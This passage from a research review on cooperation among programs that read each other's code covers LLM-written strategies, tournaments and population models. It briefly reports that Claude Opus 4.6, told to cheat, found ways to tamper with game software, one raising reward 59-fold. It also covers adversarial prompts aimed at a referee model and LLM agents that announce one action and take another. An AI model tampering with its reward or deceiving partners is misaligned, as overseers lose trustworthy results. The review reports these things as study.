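Testing each candidate program against several opponents would give a reason to write programs that read the opponent's code. Against an equal mix of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, CooperateBot averages 2, DefectBot and FairBot both average about 2.33, and PrudentBot averages 3. PrudentBot is a best reply to each of the three, but against any one of them a fixed action scores just as well, so PrudentBot beats both fixed actions only against the mix.

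PIBR's final choice would also need to change. A FairBot paired with a CooperateBot has a joint payoff of 6, the same as two FairBots, but in the first pair the player with FairBot could gain by switching to DefectBot. Before returning a pair, the algorithm should have the model search for a better reply for each player and reject the pair if it finds one.

The tests would also have to run programs that analyse each other. A proof-based FairBot does this by searching for proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that proves that pairs of programs cooperate, writing the proofs in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Such a pipeline could supply the actions that PIBR needs to calculate payoffs.

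### One program for every player

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) tests a system that avoids the conflict between two authors by having only one. A language model writes a single Python function that all ten agents run. The function receives the full state of the game and the agent's number, so it can give different agents different jobs. The model then receives the results and revises the function three times.

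One of the games was Cleanup, in which apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. An agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time it cleans, so each does better if the others clean. Gallego compared two kinds of feedback to the model. The first consisted of its previous code and the average reward. The second added measures such as how equal the rewards were and how long the apples lasted.

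With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the group earned 0.45 per time step on the first attempt, 1.79 after revisions using the reward alone, and 2.75 after revisions using the reward and the extra measures. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding figures were −1.01, 1.14 and 1.37. According to Gallego, a low reward can mean either that there are too few cleaners, so the apples run out early, or that there are too many, so the cleaners give up reward while others eat. The model can use the extra measures to work out which mistake it has made. Each condition had only three runs, and the ranges overlapped between conditions.

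In a second study, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, redesign the prompts, feedback and helper functions around the model that writes the shared program. The agent aimed either for the highest total reward or for the highest reward for the worst-off player. These are the averages for Cleanup with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where an equality of 1 means that all agents get the same:

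| Pipeline | Group reward per time step | Equality | Worst-off agent's reward per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original, designed by hand** | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| **Redesigned for total reward** | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| **Redesigned for the worst-off agent** | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

Protecting the worst-off agent lowered the group's reward from 3.12 to 2.57 with Sonnet, but hardly at all with Gemini. All four pipelines built for this aim, two per model, included an explicit fairness mechanism, which the four built for total reward lacked. The mechanism was usually a rota that gave each agent a turn at cleaning.

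This is a good way to find a plan that benefits everyone, but it does not show that self-interested players would follow it. As Gallego puts it, the cooperation is "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". An agent that could submit its own program might skip its turn to clean and still eat the apples that the others' work makes possible.

A shared program could serve as the cooperative part of a CliqueBot. Each player's program would follow the rota if all the others had the same text, and stop cleaning otherwise. But Gallego's functions do not receive the other agents' code, and the second study leaves agents with different programs to future work.

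Separate authors would also create a security problem. When Gallego instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat, it found five ways for a policy to tamper with the game's software, one of which raised the reward 59-fold. The ordinary runs showed no such cheating, but all the agents in them ran the same code, so none could gain at another's expense by tampering.

### Replying to a growing pool

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) already do what the hand calculation above called for, which is to test replies against more than one opponent. The method keeps a pool of policies and repeats four steps:

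1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average payoffs.
2. Treat the choice of policy as a game with these payoffs, and find an equilibrium mixture.
3. Find a best response to an opponent who draws a policy from this mixture.
4. Add the response to the pool.

The third step normally trains a neural network. Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025), replaced this training with a language model that reads the code of the whole mixture and writes a program to beat it. They tested this on checkers with a small model, CodeLlama 7B. After five rounds, the three original programs made up three-eighths of the pool but had only about a quarter of the weight in the equilibrium, so the newer programs were stronger on average.

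*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) added feedback and revision, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of its games was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, with 43 hand-written programs as test opponents. The resulting mixture of programs lost to its toughest test opponent by an average of 614 points when the model wrote without information about the pool, and by 67 when it had descriptions of the pool's strategies.

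The model made better use of source code when it could test and revise its reply. Hennes and colleagues scored each mixture by its average result minus its worst loss. Without revision, the mixtures scored 64 when the model saw descriptions and −54 when it saw source code, although the source-code runs varied widely. With revision, they scored 68 with descriptions and 122 with source code. The model also generally did better when it saw the five opponents with the most weight than when it saw only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on a single program, and that replying to this program alone produces a narrow strategy. PIBR always replies to a single program.

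Researchers have so far applied both methods, and similar ones such as *PolicyEvolve* (2025) and *COvolve* (2026), to competitive settings. Bachrach and colleagues leave open how to adapt their method to cooperative settings. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) include the prisoner's dilemma among the games for their version of PSRO, but their language model chooses actions and neither writes nor reads programs. They look for a strategy that is hard to exploit, which in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with fixed actions means defecting. No one seems to have tried a code-writing version of PSRO on a social dilemma.

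The second step would cause trouble there. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, so it matters little which one the algorithm finds. When programs read each other, equilibria can have different payoffs. Suppose the pool contains CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. One equilibrium consists entirely of DefectBots, which get 1 each, and another entirely of FairBots, which get 3 each. If the algorithm picks the first, the model again has to write a program to play against DefectBot, and one that always defects does as well as any other.

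Choosing the equilibrium with the highest joint payoff would avoid this. This rule resembles PIBR's final step, but it only considers mixtures where no player could gain by switching to another program in the pool. Some of the best equilibria in this pool mix FairBots with CooperateBots. If the algorithm picked one of these, PrudentBot would be a better reply than any of the three programs already in the pool, so the model could then improve on them by writing a program that reads its opponent.

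## Tournaments of visible strategies, in code and in prose

In all of these searches, the model could test and revise a program before it counted. In a tournament, authors usually submit one program each and don't know what the others will submit. Members of the online forum LessWrong have run several tournaments in which handwritten programs could read or simulate each other, but few of the programs read their opponents well. In a more recent tournament, the players wrote their strategies in English and a language model read them.

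### Programs that received each other's source code

Alex Mennen ran the first of these tournaments in 2013. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that took its opponent's source code as input and returned "C" or "D". Each entry played one round against every other entry. Defecting against a cooperator earned 3 points, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1, and cooperating against a defector 0. A program that crashed or took more than ten seconds scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector, so neither side could gain from a failure.

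*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. They scored 39, 38 and 36, while every program would have scored 40 if all 21 had cooperated.

Luck had a lot to do with this result. The winning program defected with 80% probability, but it happened to defect in 19 of its 20 matches. Three people had submitted the same program, which always cooperates, and it scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times and got a different ranking:

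| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated with CooperateBot; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| **selbram** | Simulated its opponent, but in practice defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| **BloodyShrimp** | Simulated its opponent | 34 | 34.37 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Chose at random with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
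| **rpglover64** | Chose at random with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |

The best programs were therefore the ones that nearly always defected. Selbram had meant to cooperate with programs that simulated their opponents properly, and had expected many more of them. Instead, several entries cooperated with almost anything. Some elaborate programs also failed to exploit the simple ones because their authors had prepared for elaborate opponents. One author's program cooperated with CooperateBot because the author hoped to trick programs that checked whether it did.

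Most of the programs that tried to read their opponents did so by running them. This worked badly against random programs, which could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match. Quinn's nine-second wait was a trap for simulators, since any program that ran Quinn's twice would exceed the time limit. Another entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran code. The last-place program searched its opponent's code for keywords, and it cooperated with selbram's program because it found the word "quine", a term for a program that prints its own source.

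### A safe way to simulate

In the 2014 tournament, programs could not read each other's source code, but they could run their opponent from any history of moves they chose, with a time limit. The base game was now an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Eleven programs played each other, the lower-scoring half was eliminated, and the rest played again in the same way until one program was left or the survivors tied. The organiser repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times.

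CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place. In 963 of the 1,000 runs they tied with a third program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, because all three cooperated with each other throughout the final. Their strategies were similar. Each simulated the opponent to see whether it would punish a defection, then cooperated if it would and defected if it would not.

This result was much more cooperative than in 2013, but simulation was not the only change. Matches also lasted 100 rounds, so programs could retaliate. A variant of tit-for-tat that never simulated its opponents had the second-highest average score, although it never reached the last stage.

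Unlike retaliation, however, simulation can remove the temptation to defect in a known last round. One participant described a program that cooperates until someone defects and defects from then on. In round 98, it also simulates the last two rounds and defects immediately if the opponent is going to defect in either. An opponent that cooperates to the end earns 9 in the last three rounds. One that plans to defect only in round 100 faces three defections and earns at most 3, and one that first defects in round 98 earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Cooperating in all 100 rounds is therefore a best response, provided that the opponent doesn't randomise and the simulation finishes in time.

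### Cliques and loopholes

*The Darwin Game* (2020), a later LessWrong tournament, combined a repeated game with a changing population of programs. Some players formed a clique and agreed to submit versions of CloneBot, which would check each other's code and then cooperate. A player called Measure declined to join and asked how surprised the members would be if someone got around the check. One player later admitted to betraying the clique by submitting MimicBot.

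The two early leaders, MeasureBot and EarlyBirdMimicBot, exploited loopholes in the tournament's software. EarlyBirdMimicBot eventually outlasted every other program, but because it used a loophole, its victory is weak evidence about which strategies do well when programs can read each other. The victory does show that a clique needs a code check that neither outsiders nor its own members can evade.

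### Strategies written in English

Michael Glass argues that anyone entering such a tournament today would have their program send the opponent's code to a language model and act on the model's summary. The summary would then matter more than the program. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass therefore replaces the programs with short texts in which players describe their strategies.

In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. Here the sum is 60 units, and the dictator either shares it equally or takes it all. As referee, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' texts, applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient's text and returns a decision. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy in the tournament, including a copy of itself.

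A player who receives v units scores ln(1 + v). Taking everything is therefore worth ln 61 ≈ 4.11 to the dictator, and half is worth ln 31 ≈ 3.43 to either player. Sharing costs the dictator 0.68 and gives the recipient 3.43, so one share received makes up for about five given. Added up over both roles, an encounter between two players is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 takes |
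|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **Player 1 takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

These are the nine strategies, with the number of opponents (counting a copy of itself) that each one shared with and received a share from:

| Strategy | When it shares | Shared with | Received from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | If the recipient would share with Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
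| **Cooperation coalition** | If the recipient is cooperative, but not too generous to others | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | If the recipient shares with reciprocators and not with others | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | If the recipient seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
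| **Universalizability** | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | If the recipient's choice depends on its opponent in a way that simple code could not capture | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Mirror is the closest to FairBot. Cooperation coalition resembles PrudentBot because it takes from players who would share with anyone. It is stricter, though, and takes from four strategies that share with it, three of which are conditional.

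Only the top three strategies are undominated. For each of the other six, some strategy does at least as well against every opponent in the pool and better against at least one. Selfish, for example, never does better than Cooperation coalition. A population of only Selfish players is still an equilibrium, as is a pair of DefectBots. Glass argues that authors would avoid Selfish if they thought any of the nine strategies might appear, because Cooperation coalition would then earn more on average.

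### Two stable mixes

To find out which strategies would last, Glass used a population model. If fⱼ is the share of players who use strategy j, and Aᵢⱼ is what strategy i earns against it, then strategy i earns Rᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼAᵢⱼ on average. The mix is stationary when

fᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βRₖ).

The number β measures how strongly players favour strategies that earn more. At β = 1 all nine remain fairly common, from Mirror at 19.8% to Selfish at 1.6%. At β = 20, the model settled into one of two mixes, depending on where it started:

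| Mix | Main strategies | Share of 2,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement** | Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, about a third each | 79.6% |
| **Protection** | Mirror 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each | 20.4% |

In both mixes, nearly every encounter ends in sharing, but the mixes differ in how they treat Generous. Because Generous always shares, it gives defectors someone to exploit, as CooperateBots do among FairBots. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous and so drives it out. Chivalry instead takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so exploiting Generous loses them more than they gain.

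As a result, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry take from each other, although both share with Mirror and take from Selfish. Each gets 4.11 from their encounter instead of a possible 6.87. Glass points out that little is at stake between them, since average welfare in the two mixes differs by only 0.3%.

Cooperation coalition usually wins this contest because it earns more at the start. When all nine strategies are equally common, it earns an average of 6.56, compared with 6.41 for Chivalry. With β = 20, that lead makes players about 20 times as likely to choose it as Chivalry in the next step. To win, Chivalry generally needs a starting share of at least 10% plus 1.3 times Cooperation coalition's share.

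Protection is also the more fragile mix. It disappears if about 11% of authors choose their strategies to maximise everyone's total payoff and the rest maximise their own. When Glass had this whole group commit to one strategy and let the other authors adjust, Cooperation coalition came first, with Chivalry and Mirror almost level, because all three discourage others from choosing exploitative strategies. Generous, which such authors might be expected to submit, came eighth out of nine.

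### The referee's friendly answer

Mirror's rule doesn't always determine what Mirror does. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each shares if and only if the other would, which is consistent with both sharing or both taking. FairBot settles which outcome occurs with a proof, and grounded FairBot does so by occasionally cooperating without checking what its opponent would do. Mirror's text gives no way to choose between the two outcomes, so the referee has to.

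When Claude, the referee, applied Mirror's rule to Universalizability, it had to decide whether copies of Mirror would share with each other. It compared them to tit-for-tat players, called Mirror "cooperative in nature" and concluded that they would. Glass defends this as the reading that best fits what the author of such a text would want. That seems right as an interpretation, but it means part of the cooperation comes from the referee.

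Mirror's first place depends on this choice. If the referee had decided that two Mirrors take from each other, Universalizability would then take from Mirror, and Mirror would take in return. Each of these two encounters would lower Mirror's score by 2.76 points. With every other decision unchanged, Mirror would score 53.54 and fall to fifth.

A strategy's text can also settle the matter. Chivalry's decision depends only on how the recipient would treat someone who always shares, so when it meets a copy of itself, the chain of questions ends at Generous. Conditional cooperator's text instructs the referee to treat plausible ambiguity as a sign of cooperation. Glass says that Universalizability also avoids circularity, but it doesn't when it meets a copy of itself, because its decision then depends on the original question of whether copies of Universalizability share with each other.

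One way to measure the referee's influence would be to reword Mirror's rule as "take if and only if the recipient would take from me", which is logically the same but sounds less friendly. If the referee had two Mirrors take from each other under this wording, that would show that the result depends on the rule's tone.

The referee also has nothing to gain from its decisions. Glass suggests models that defect in ordinary single-round games might cooperate if they could read the opponent's policy. The tournament can't show this, because Claude was following written instructions, not playing for itself.

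### Agreement among readers

In a program game, each player would rely on its own reader, and two readers might understand the same text differently. Here a single model read for everyone, so when it worked out what a recipient would do, it was predicting its own later ruling. To see how much depended on the choice of referee, Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 decide all 81 cases again:

| Readers | Same decision | Agreement |
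|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol** | 79 of 81 | 97.5% |
| **Opus 4.6 and Fable 5** | 78 of 81 | 96.3% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5** | 76 of 81 | 93.8% |

(Fable's safety filters wrongly blocked eight cases involving Chivalry's text, and Claude Opus 4.8 decided those instead.)

Eighteen of these cases were easy, because the reader only had to apply "I always share" or "I always take". The other 63 required some interpretation, and Sol and Fable agreed on 58 of them, or 92%. That is still high, especially since the texts total only about 500 words and leave a lot unspecified.

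The readers disagreed on five cases, and Opus was in the majority each time. They differed on whether Intelligence counts as reciprocal, whether Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are too generous for Cooperation coalition, and how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should treat each other.

A single disputed decision can change the ranking. If Cooperation coalition had shared with Anti-exploiter, Anti-exploiter would have gained 3.43 points and risen from fifth place to a tie with Mirror for first. The dictator loses only 0.68 points if the referee wrongly has it share, but a recipient loses 3.43 if the referee wrongly classes it as undeserving. Strategy writers therefore have a strong reason to write texts that readers will recognise as cooperative.

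### The payoffs and the pool

This game is designed so that sharing takes little from the giver compared with what the recipient gains. Sharing a fixed sum creates no extra money, so it can benefit the two players jointly only because the logarithm makes the first 30 units worth much more than the next 30. In the linear model of gradient learners, cooperation is worthwhile when the opponent's responsiveness is above the ratio of cost to benefit, which is about 0.2 here, compared with 1/3 for Hutter's payoffs.

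To test this, Glass kept the referee's decisions and varied σ, the value of half the sum relative to the whole. At σ = 0.5, where a player values each unit equally, Selfish ties with the three undominated strategies at a quarter of the population each. Selfish takes over at lower values and quickly disappears at higher ones, falling to 9% at σ = 0.51 and under 0.1% at 0.55. Conditional sharing therefore doesn't need payoffs as favourable as the original game's, where σ ≈ 0.835. But the protection mix is stable only above σ = 0.8, which with logarithmic payoffs means a sum of more than about 26 units.

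Mirror leads Cooperation coalition by only 0.05 points, and small changes would reverse their order. Cooperation coalition would come first if the sum were 56 units instead of 60 and the referee made the same decisions. It would also come first if a second player had submitted Generous, since it would take from both Generous players.

The choice of strategies favoured cooperation in other ways. The nine strategies come from texts that people submitted or language models suggested, but seven are conditional and only one always takes. A rule against collusion excluded secret handshakes, so nobody could submit a CliqueBot. Glass acknowledges that no strategy can be best in every pool, because someone could always write another that recognises it and treats it differently.

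### Misleading the reader

When Glass announced the game on LessWrong in November 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as referee, one commenter predicted that it would become a contest in writing adversarial prompts, where the best strategy would be a text that made any model reading it decide in its author's favour, whatever the opponent's rule. Glass replied that a person reviews the submissions and rejects clear attempts at this. The commenter had also suggested going back to programs, but Glass thought this had proved unworkable because it is too hard to write a program that can analyse others as complex as itself.

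The 2013 results only partly support that view. Reading code worked badly in that tournament, but hobbyists wrote the programs in an unfamiliar language, long before they could ask a language model for help. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's matches are a more recent test of misleading programs, and the deceptive players in them did not substantially outscore their opponents.

A player can deceive others more easily when its words don't determine its actions. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models first make a private plan, then announce what they intend to do, and choose freely after hearing everyone's announcements. In later rounds, they see how much they trusted each other player after the previous round. A model can therefore announce one action and take another, though this somewhat damages its reputation. In Glass's game, the text that the recipient's reader sees also determines what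 the player does, so a player can deceive others only by getting the reader to misjudge that text.

This can happen without hidden instructions. Anti-exploiter shares with recipients that could be described as kind, cooperative or generous. The referee decided that Cooperation coalition qualified, and its text does mention cooperation a lot. But when the roles were reversed, Cooperation coalition took everything from Anti-exploiter. Mirror's rule prevents this mistake, as long as the referee applies it correctly, because it depends on how the recipient would treat Mirror.

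## Which strategies spread in populations of visible programs

In Glass's model, authors gradually moved toward the prose strategies that earned more, and the population settled into one of two stable mixes. Other researchers have studied which strategies spread when they are written as code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs, while Duclaux and colleagues used a fixed library and varied how much information each program could get about its opponent.

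### The replicator equation

Both studies use replicator dynamics, the population model from the earlier example with three programs. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in the population, and let Aᵢⱼ be the average payoff that type i earns against type j. If players meet at random, type i earns (Ax)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ, and the population's mean payoff is xᵀAx = Σᵢ xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ. The share of type i then changes at the rate

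dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

For example, if a type makes up 20% of the population and earns 3 when the average is 2.5, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.1. The formula printed in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study omits the brackets around the difference and reads xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx. In this example it gives 0.6 − 2.5 = −1.9, so the type would shrink even though it earns more than the average. Their description in words matches the correct equation, so this is probably a misprint.

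A population entirely of type j can resist a few newcomers of type i if Aⱼⱼ is greater than Aᵢⱼ, meaning that the residents do better against each other than the newcomers do against them. The equation never creates new types, so a type whose share is zero stays at zero, however well it would have done.

### Three types of Kimi-K2

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied this model to the three types of Kimi-K2 player from their matches: payoff maximisers, cooperative players and deceptive players. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they calculated the payoffs from 50-round matches.

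In the Coin Game, the population ended up consisting of payoff maximisers whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative players and populations of deceptive players were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is simple to write, whereas a Coin Game program has to account for positions and timing.

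As payoff maximisers spread in the Coin Game and cooperative players disappear, payoffs probably fall across the population, because every type generally earned the most against cooperative players in the earlier matches.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of deceptive players may still cooperate often, because "deceptive" describes their instructions, not their moves. Kimi-K2 tended to settle on variants of tit-for-tat in this game. If several types of player did so, they would earn almost the same against each other. The replicator equation treats average payoffs as exact, so small errors in them could then decide which populations appear stable.

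### Why this is weaker than a program equilibrium

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. However, a stable population in their model only has to withstand the two other types, while a program equilibrium must withstand every possible replacement program.

Two tit-for-tat programs are not in equilibrium in a 50-round match, because a program that defects only in the last round earns more. A population of tit-for-tat programs would still look stable if neither of the other types wrote such a program.

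Each type stands for all the programs that Kimi-K2 writes under one instruction, and the population model uses only their average payoff. A cooperative type could therefore do well even if some of its programs were easy to exploit. To test for an equilibrium, researchers would have to search for better replies to the programs that a stable population submits.

### A similar pattern without visible code

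The prisoner's dilemma result might seem to show that visible code can support cooperation. However, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* found a similar pattern among programs that could see only past moves. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o with the basic prompt, where each column shows what one attitude earned against each kind of opponent:

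| Opponent | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Neutral player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Aggressive players earn 1.81 against each other, while cooperative or neutral newcomers earn 1.55 against them. Cooperative players earn 3.00 against each other, while an aggressive newcomer earns 2.09 against them. Aggressive and cooperative populations can therefore each keep the other out, much like the deceptive and cooperative populations in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study.

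To see which attitude would take over, the researchers used a Moran process, a population model that includes chance. Each of 12 players plays all the others. One player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, then gets a copy, which replaces a player chosen at random. This repeats until all 12 have the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. The table shows how often aggression took over in 100 runs for five combinations of model and prompt:

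| | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o, basic prompt** | 14% | 66% |
| **ChatGPT-4o, after criticising its own strategy** | 19% | 49% |
| **ChatGPT-4o, with a real-world scenario** | 13% | 35% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt** | 4% | 36% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after criticising its own strategy** | 16% | 50% |
| **Expected if payoffs made no difference** | 33% | 67% |

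Aggression was usually at a disadvantage, except with ChatGPT-4o, the basic prompt and eight aggressive players. In that population, an aggressive player initially faces seven aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral opponents, and its average payoff is 1.94. A cooperative player faces eight aggressive, one cooperative and two neutral opponents, and also averages 1.94. Because the payoffs are equal, aggression takes over about as often as its starting share predicts.

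Mistakes weakened selection. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, populations of Claude's self-criticised strategies ended up aggressive in 37% of runs with a balanced start and 60% of runs with an aggressive start. The researchers suggest that mistakes make aggression harder to recognise. A simpler explanation is that the payoffs became nearly equal. Aggressive players earned only 0.03 less per round than cooperative ones against each kind of opponent, and both percentages are close to what chance would produce.

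These results don't rule out an effect of visible code in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study. Reading each other's programs could help cooperation take over, for example by letting it spread from a smaller starting share. But two stable populations, one of them cooperative, can also arise without visible code.

Cooperation may be harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users copied the model and attitude of users who earned more. With groups of 64, users who had asked for selfish strategies made up 81% to 91% of the final population in all three games tested, and total payoffs were only 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. With groups of four, the selfish share was 57% to 91%. The programs received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out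 a defector for punishment. Visible programs might help players identify defectors, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave larger groups to future work.

### Eight programs with proved outcomes

Duclaux and colleagues studied a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. This is Hutter's game with 10 subtracted from each payoff and the result divided by 10.

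Their main library has eight programs:

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Always cooperates |
| **DefectBot** | Always defects |
| **TitForTatBot** | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | Cooperates if the opponent would defect against DefectBot |
| **OBot** | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
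| **EBot** | Cooperates if the opponent would defect against DefectBot but cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| **DupocBot** | Cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent cooperates with it |
| **CupodBot** | Defects if it finds such a proof that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates |

DupocBot is a FairBot with a limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcomes in Lean 4, except for two pairings that depend on an unsolved question in logic. In one, DupocBot plays DBot, which cooperates because DupocBot would fail to find a proof against DefectBot and so defect. To cooperate with DBot, DupocBot would have to prove this failure within its own length limit, and nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. The main results assume that DupocBot does not find one, so it defects while DBot cooperates.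 DupocBot's pairing with EBot raises the same problem.

When programs can identify their opponents exactly, this game has three groups of equilibria. In one, the players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both players choose at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate in 11 of 18 games on average.

Duclaux and colleagues then ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting mixes. Every run ended in full cooperation, and in 955 the survivors were CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. These three always cooperate with each other, so each earns 2 whatever their proportions. The same tie allowed drift in the earlier three-program example, but replicator dynamics leave out chance, so here the proportions stay fixed.

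### What partial transparency means

In the model of partial transparency, each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program its opponent may have submitted. The transparency map τ determines this belief from the program the opponent did submit. If the players submit π₁ and π₂, Player 1 plays π₁(τ(π₂)) and Player 2 plays π₂(τ(π₁)).

Each of the eight programs has a version that acts on beliefs about its opponent. This version works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the caution parameter.

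Suppose that the only two programs are DefectBot and this version of DupocBot, and that every belief assigns probability 0.8 to the true program. DupocBot then assigns probability 0.8 to cooperation when it faces a copy of itself and 0.2 when it faces DefectBot. With α = 0.7, it cooperates with its copy and defects against DefectBot, so two DupocBots earn 2 each, and a player who switches to DefectBot gets 0. With α = 0.9, DupocBot defects even against its copy. With α = 0.1, it cooperates with both programs, and DefectBot earns 3 against it.

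To compare different maps, Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as

t = 1 − H / log₂N,

where N is the number of programs, log₂N is the initial uncertainty in bits if all of them are equally likely, and H is the average uncertainty left after seeing one program drawn at random from the belief. In the two-program example, a probability of 0.8 on the true program leaves 0.72 bits out of 1, so t = 0.28. If α is 0.8, this is the minimum for cooperation. If α is 0.9, the belief must put a probability of at least 0.9 on the true program, which requires t = 0.53.

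Partial information about an opponent's program helps only if it reveals changes in behaviour. Suppose each player can switch to a program that takes any action they choose, without changing the belief that the opponent's program receives. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the game then has the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game, as long as the players don't choose their programs at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A network exploits such a gap in its opponent's information when it passes the opponent's probe but defects in the actual game.

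### How much transparency cooperation needs

The experiments used two kinds of map, each of which gives more probability to programs that resemble the true one. Behavioural maps count the opponents against which two programs act differently. Syntactic maps compare the structure of their code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared:

| Caution α | Behavioural map | Syntactic map |
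|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1.0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same thresholds determined the outcome of the replicator dynamics. At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. With behavioural maps, populations in three narrow ranges of low transparency instead cycled among four programs, and on average about 20% of encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

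Whether populations cooperate depends on the kind of information programs get about each other, as well as the amount. At a caution level of 0.9 and a transparency of 0.7, for example, populations cooperate if programs learn about their opponent's behaviour, but not if they learn about the structure of its code.

Duclaux and colleagues changed transparency while keeping the payoffs and the library the same, so their experiment is good evidence that transparency can cause cooperation among such programs. Each game lasted only one round, so repeated play cannot explain the result. Comparing Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study with *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* would not isolate the effect of transparency. Players could always see their opponent's code in the first study and never in the second, but the studies also used different models and instructions.

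The exact thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs. A given opponent always produces the same belief, so a program given the transparency map could often identify its opponent. In the two-program example, it could infer that a belief of "80% DupocBot" always means the opponent is DupocBot. The eight programs don't make this inference, and they all share one caution level, which the players cannot change. If players could choose a lower level, they might be able to cooperate with much less transparency.

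The simple thresholds also depend on the unsolved question about proof length. If DupocBot can find the short proofs after all, high transparency still produces full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, fully cooperative equilibria would also appear in some ranges of low transparency and disappear before the main threshold, so more transparency would sometimes mean less cooperation.

### How much depends on the pool

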